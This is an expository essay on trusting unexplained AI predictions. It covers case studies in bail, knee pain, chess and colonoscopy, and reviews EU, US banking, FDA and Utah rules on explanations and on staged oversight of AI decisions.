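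Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and heavy-faced defendants 7 points less often. People working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern. One group of people proposed the explanation and another checked it, which is much better than asking whether anyone can think of a story for a strange pattern.

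It still doesn't show that grooming *causes* judges to release people. Well-groomed defendants might differ in some other way that judges notice, though the researchers found no sign that grooming was merely a proxy for drug use, mental illness or poverty. In another experiment, volunteers acting as judges were more likely to jail defendants whose photographs had been randomly altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced, but real judges may decide differently. A court could test this properly by offering a random half of defendants a shower, a razor and a clean shirt before their hearings.

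### Pain that the usual scale misses

Doctors usually grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale that British researchers devised in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could be outside the knee, such as stress, or it could be something inside the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network on X-rays from a study of more than 4,000 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Most such networks learn to copy doctors' grades of the X-rays, but this one learned to predict how much pain the patients reported. The doctors' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

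The result suggests that much of the extra pain has a physical source that shows up on an X-ray. This matters because doctors use the grade to help decide who gets a knee replacement, so patients whose damage doesn't fit the scale may miss out on surgery. But Pierson and colleagues achieved less than Ludwig and Mullainathan. They narrowed down where to look for the damage, but they did not identify it in a form that a doctor could learn to see, and most of the gap remained.

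Caution is also needed because networks can recognise a patient's race from X-rays, and the refried-beans study showed how much irrelevant information a picture of a knee can contain. A network that recognised Black patients and predicted more pain for them would also appear to explain part of the gap. Comparing the two knees of the same patient is a good check, because race can't explain how the network tells which one hurts more. It would take a trial to show that a new measure should change who has surgery, since a knee can hurt because of damage that a replacement wouldn't fix.

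### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

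AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. For each comparison, they looked for a set of weights *v*, with as few large entries as possible, that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*. Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's list of numbers for a position in the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the list for the matching position in a rejected one. They treated each *v* as a possible concept, meaning something that the better plan had more of.

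The researchers kept a candidate concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts matched patterns in human games at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's.

In one of the remaining puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance justified this seemingly wasteful detour because it weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

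Each grandmaster tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The players had no description of the concepts, which the researchers admit they can't fully put into words. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples.

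The study is small, and it counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but a comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would be more convincing. The study had no such group, though it did make this comparison with weaker versions of AlphaZero, and those taught with random positions improved much less than those taught with examples of a concept.

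### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can be certain of an answer without understanding where it came from. In early November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with an AI system, which found the proof on the third day of its run. The theorem implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean, a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, confirmed the result.

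Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain why the checker matters so much. They start with the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. No person could read the whole calculation, but Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at each step because it followed their method.

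Suppose instead that a neural network had learned from examples to recognise which maps need only four colours, had never made a mistake, and approved all 1,834 cases within a minute. Duede and Davey say that its record would give mathematicians good evidence but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody would know what method the network had used. If the network also wrote out a proof that passed a checker that people understand, mathematicians would have that knowledge, even if the proof was too long for anyone to read. Someone would still have to make sure that the formal statement the computer checked means the same as the original conjecture.

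The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. Their understanding adds little to the certainty that the theorem is true, but it helps mathematicians see which part of the argument made the proof succeed and whether the same idea could solve another problem.

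Few predictions about people can have a certificate of this kind. A proof shows that a conclusion must be true if its premises are, but nothing in Anna's application makes it certain whether she will default. A computer could prove something about the bank's model, for instance that a higher income never raises an applicant's predicted risk. That guarantee would be useful, but it would hold even if the model's predictions were terrible. The nearest equivalent for people is a prediction that leads to a decisive test. If a model flags a mole as cancerous and a biopsy finds cancer, the patient can rely on the biopsy, but Anna's bank has no such test for whether she will default.

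### Borrowing against future understanding

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, uses the term *intellectual debt* for using answers now and leaving the explanations for later. He adapted it from "technical debt", which programmers take on when they write quick, untidy code that somebody will have to fix. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), he accepts that medicine has always used some treatments before it could explain them, as it did with aspirin. He also accepts that some intellectual debts are harmless, such as using a program's recipe for a good pizza without knowing why it works. He worries that machine learning makes these debts so easy to take on that they will build up and combine.

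Drugs show why combinations are a problem. Doctors who know how two drugs work can often predict that they will interfere with each other, but otherwise the pair has to be tested. Ten unexplained drugs make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950, not counting combinations of three. Zittrain also describes two booksellers on Amazon whose programs set prices automatically. The first always charged slightly less than the second, and the second always charged about 27% more than the first, so together they pushed the price of an ordinary book about flies above a million dollars. Both rules were simple and worked well enough alone. If the programs had been inscrutable models, it would have been much harder to discover what had gone wrong.

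The debt can also grow because people lose knowledge they already had. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compares colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

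Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The worry is that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas themselves, since they weren't following the system's advice in these later procedures.

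The study can't establish that, because it wasn't randomized. Other things may have changed in those months, and patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed from those who had one with it. Critics also pointed out that the doctors became much busier. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

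The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, which is also lower than the rate before the system was introduced, even though such systems usually help doctors find more. A change in workload or in the mix of patients would explain both falls, while a loss of skill would most naturally explain only the fall without AI. The study justifies running a better one, in which randomly chosen doctors use the system for several months and then all the doctors work without it.

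Losing a skill isn't always a serious harm. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. The loss matters more if the system sometimes breaks down, if doctors move to hospitals that don't have it, or if someone needs the skill to notice the system's mistakes. It also matters for discovery. The mathematicians who studied knots could use the network's hint because they knew a great deal about knots, and a generation that had only ever looked up the answers might not have been able to use it. Hospitals could switch the system off for some examinations to keep doctors in practice, but if the system does help, the patients in those examinations would get worse care.

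### Whether acting creates a duty to find out why

An organisation that acts on an unexplained prediction might owe it to the people affected to look for the explanation afterwards. The case for this is strong when the organisation's ignorance harms them. If Anna's bank refuses 1,000 people with a 28% risk of default, it turns away about 720 who would have repaid. Knowing why the pattern holds might help the bank identify some of them. The bank benefits from the pattern and holds the data, so it is better placed to investigate than the people it refuses.

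Nobody can have a duty to succeed in explaining why a prediction works. Doctors in 1900 had no way to find out how aspirin worked, and withholding it until they did would have been cruel. Even a duty to try must be weighed against other uses of the money. A hospital with a reliable but unexplained test may save more lives by paying for a trial of a new treatment than by studying why the test works. The formula for deciding which ideas to pursue also applies here, provided it includes the benefits to the people the predictions affect. The duty should be strongest when a pattern affects many people who didn't choose to be judged by it and investigating it would be fairly cheap.

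It should also fall mainly on institutions. Susan can't study photographs of retinas between appointments, but her hospital can keep the photographs, predictions and patients' later results, and let researchers use them with suitable privacy protection. Zittrain suggests keeping something like a balance sheet of intellectual debts. A hospital's version could list the unexplained predictions it relies on, the decisions that depend on each, and when somebody last tried to explain them.

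A plausible explanation wouldn't be enough to fulfil the duty. If the bank's phone calls suggested that people who type in lower case forget their payments, it could run the text-reminder test on all its borrowers, not just the lower-case typists. Suppose the reminders cut defaults from 28% to 16% among the lower-case typists and made almost no difference to the others. Forgetfulness would then explain most of the pattern, and the bank could lend to people like Anna and send them reminders. It would also know that her injured hand was relevant, since typing in lower case because of a plaster cast isn't a sign of forgetfulness. If the reminders made no difference, the bank should test the next most likely explanation. It could reasonably stop once further tests would probably cost more than they were worth to the bank and its applicants together.

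## What laws and regulators require before a prediction is used

European data-protection law and American credit law both entitle Anna to some account of the bank's refusal, though they differ in what it must contain. Neither requires the bank to find out why the typing pattern it uses works. Medical regulators care much more about evidence that a model works, and mostly leave it to doctors to explain things to patients.

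### Europe's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

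A lender might try to avoid these rules by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely prevented this in a 2023 case about the German credit scorer SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, producing a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Anna's bank probably couldn't avoid the rules by having an officer sign whatever the model recommends, either.

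The leading case on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. It said anything more was a trade secret. A Viennese court's expert thought CK should get the formula and her value for each factor. He also thought she should get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

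The EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also can't refuse on the grounds that the calculation is complicated. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell someone how much different data would have changed their result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

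According to the judgment, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. That is very close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, and this rule comes closer than the others discussed here to the view that people are owed reasons. But the right would only partly help Anna. The bank could probably comply by telling her that she would have got the loan if she had typed her name with capitals. It wouldn't have to say why typing predicts default, so she still couldn't tell whether her injured hand mattered.

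A more basic criticism is that the ruling doesn't ensure that the explanation is accurate. The Viennese court had asked whether people must receive enough information to check it, and warned that companies could otherwise give incorrect information. The CJEU's answer requires companies to describe what they "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the law. But it said only that people can verify their own personal data. In Cordasco and Véliz's terms, the law requires a reliable explanation but doesn't ensure that the person who receives it can verify it.

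In CK's case something was obviously wrong, because a very good score doesn't explain a refusal. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would be much harder to catch. Data-protection authorities can demand the company's records, but somebody has to suspect a problem first. If the company can't interpret its own model, it might not know that its explanation was false, particularly if the explanation came from a second, simpler program.

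### Article 86 and its start date

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made partly by a person. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. It must also significantly affect the person asking, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will mainly be used for decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover.

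The EU AI Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scorers as high-risk. Article 86 therefore formally applies now, but it probably covers few systems until then.

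Some applicants may have to wait much longer. The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on the new date only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Anna's bank introduced its model in 2026 and never redesigned it, she might never get an explanation under Article 86. Her right to one could depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant change.

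The European consumer organisation BEUC warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without official guidelines the right to an explanation could become "a purely formal obligation". It wants companies to volunteer explanations that would help people recognise a breach of the law, such as poor data, inadequate testing or a lack of real human oversight. This would give Anna some of the information that Selbst and Barocas want developers to record. She might not be able to judge the bank's tests herself, but she could take the details to a regulator who can.

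### American notices of refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses an application to send an *adverse action notice* giving its reasons or, in some cases, to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so it isn't enough to tell her that she did not reach the lender's required score.

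The notice has to identify the factors that counted against the applicant, but the official commentary on Regulation B says that the lender need not describe how or why they did. The commentary also requires the lender to disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to her. Regulators therefore expected lenders to use some nonintuitive patterns, and required disclosure instead of banning them. Anna's bank could probably comply with this rule by telling her that the reason was "use of capital letters on the application."

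Such a notice may also be useless for planning ahead. Under the residence rule Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who had lived at her address for three years would have gained 12 points by moving. A lender could lawfully give "length of residence" as the reason for refusing her, and she would assume she had moved too recently.

Lenders also have some freedom in how they pick the principal reasons. The commentary accepts comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and it also accepts comparing them with the average for people who only just passed. These invented figures show how much the choice can matter:

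| Factor | Anna's points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 21 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Typing | 5 | 14 | 14 |

Compared with all applicants, Anna is furthest behind on income, by 12 points. Compared with people who just passed, she is nine points behind on typing and only one behind on income. Both comparisons are accurate, but only the second shows her why she was refused and those people weren't. An inscrutable model makes the choice harder because it may not score each factor separately, in which case the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed.

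Federal guidance on these notices has weakened since 2025. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular saying that lenders had to give specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders can't tick a reason on a sample form if it doesn't accurately state why they refused someone. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that they can't rely on overly broad reasons either.

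Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the later circular went against existing law and created uncertainty. In early 2026, the circular's entry in the same library, NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), showed no withdrawal. Circulars only state how the agency reads the law, so withdrawing one may make enforcement less likely but doesn't remove the duty to give specific reasons.

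Once Anna has been given reasons, American law gives her fewer rights than European law does. The notice tells her which factors counted, but Regulation B doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision.

### Bank supervisors and results that make sense

Other American rules cover how banks test their models, mainly to protect the banks from relying on bad ones. These rules have moved towards judging models by their performance.

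In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), called for sound theory and logic behind a model, design choices consistent with published research, and a comparison of the model's outputs with what later happened. The full text, from the OCC (2011), allowed but did not require this comparison to include expert judgement to "check the intuition behind the outcomes and confirm that the results make sense". An examiner who read the guidance could still reasonably have asked Anna's bank what typing had to do with debt.

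The guidance combined two of the philosophical views by calling for both evidence that a model was reliable and some understanding of why it worked. Banks were also to record why staff had overruled a model and how those decisions turned out. Overrides that kept improving the results were a sign that the model needed revision.

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version will matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

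According to the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, evaluating a model's theory may be important for some models, while measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. The guidance still recommends reviewing whether results are reasonable and using outcomes to test any expert judgement a model relies on, but it omits the earlier sentence about intuition and the earlier advice on overrides. It covers ordinary machine learning but not generative AI or agents.

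This standard is closer to reliabilism, and the typing pattern would meet it more easily. It is also less binding, because the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

The change should only partly reassure a reliabilist, because the guidance now defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that helped the bank overcharge people like Anna could be accurate and pose little financial risk to the bank. Reliability tests protect the people affected only if they measure what matters to those people.

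### What medical regulators ask of a model

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most AI that diagnoses disease as a medical device. Makers must provide evidence that a device is safe and works for a stated use, but the FDA has no general rule requiring them to explain how the device reaches its answers. Of the views discussed earlier, this is closest to London's, which would give each model something like a licence for one task.

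An early example was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Their targets, set beforehand, were to detect at least 85% of those with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. The system achieved about 87% and 91%. Testing it in the kind of clinic where doctors would use it addressed many of the problems that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays. However, the trial measured only diagnostic accuracy, so it did not show whether the system helped patients keep more of their sight.

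Most AI medical devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often with only a test on stored images as evidence. The law also lets makers agree on certain future changes with the FDA in advance, so that they can update a model without applying again. This is useful when patients or scanners change, but each update makes the model's earlier record slightly less informative about its current performance.

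Explanation matters more in deciding which software the FDA regulates at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and aren't meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. So a readable model that recommends a drug from a patient's records might reach doctors without FDA review, while the model that predicts Dave's survival from images of his retinas would need it.

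The exemption in effect accepts a doctor's review in place of the regulator's. That makes sense when the doctor can check the program's reasons against what she knows, such as a warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. It is much riskier when the reasons look sensible but are wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model misled clinicians almost as badly with explanations as without them.

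The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among the uses for which EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. Makers will then have to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and oversee the system, although the Commission may limit duties that existing product law already covers equally well. These duties mostly concern what doctors can understand. Article 86 doesn't generally cover medical devices, so Dave would have to rely on Susan, and on the ordinary rules of informed consent, to learn how a model had affected her advice.

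### Extending trust in stages in Utah

Regulators can allow a system to act on the condition that people check its decisions, and reduce the checking over time. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

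This applies reliabilism, since the system is given more freedom as its record grows. The order of the stages makes sense because approval can prevent a bad prescription that a later review could only correct. The stages are more likely to expose common mistakes than rare ones. If the system makes a certain mistake with one patient in 50, there is an 87% chance of seeing it at least once in the first 100 patients. If it makes the mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10% in the first 100 and 39% in the first 500. Even after 500 patients without a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but would be alarming for chemotherapy.

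The weekly sample is good at catching sudden failures. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week and a physician checks 50 of them at random. If an update made 10% of prescriptions wrong, the next sample would almost certainly include a wrong one. Rare mistakes would take longer to find. Because the physician checks one case in 20, an average of 20 patients would receive a given kind of wrong prescription before one appeared in the sample, however rare the mistake.

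These figures are reliable only if the physician recognises the system's mistakes. If she has only the information the system had, she can't tell that a patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, or that the rash is a different condition. She may also approve a doubtful choice because the system has already made it. Reviewing prescriptions also doesn't show whether patients' skin got better, and the first 500 patients may differ from the people who use the service once it is well known.

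The scheme is least informative about predictions that go beyond what doctors can judge. If the system had correctly learned which patients respond to which cream, a physician might mark its best choices as errors. If she agreed with every choice, that would show only that the system prescribes much as she does. Utah could learn more by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's answer. When the physician and the system disagreed and both treatments were reasonable, the state could have one picked at random and the patient's skin checked after a few months.
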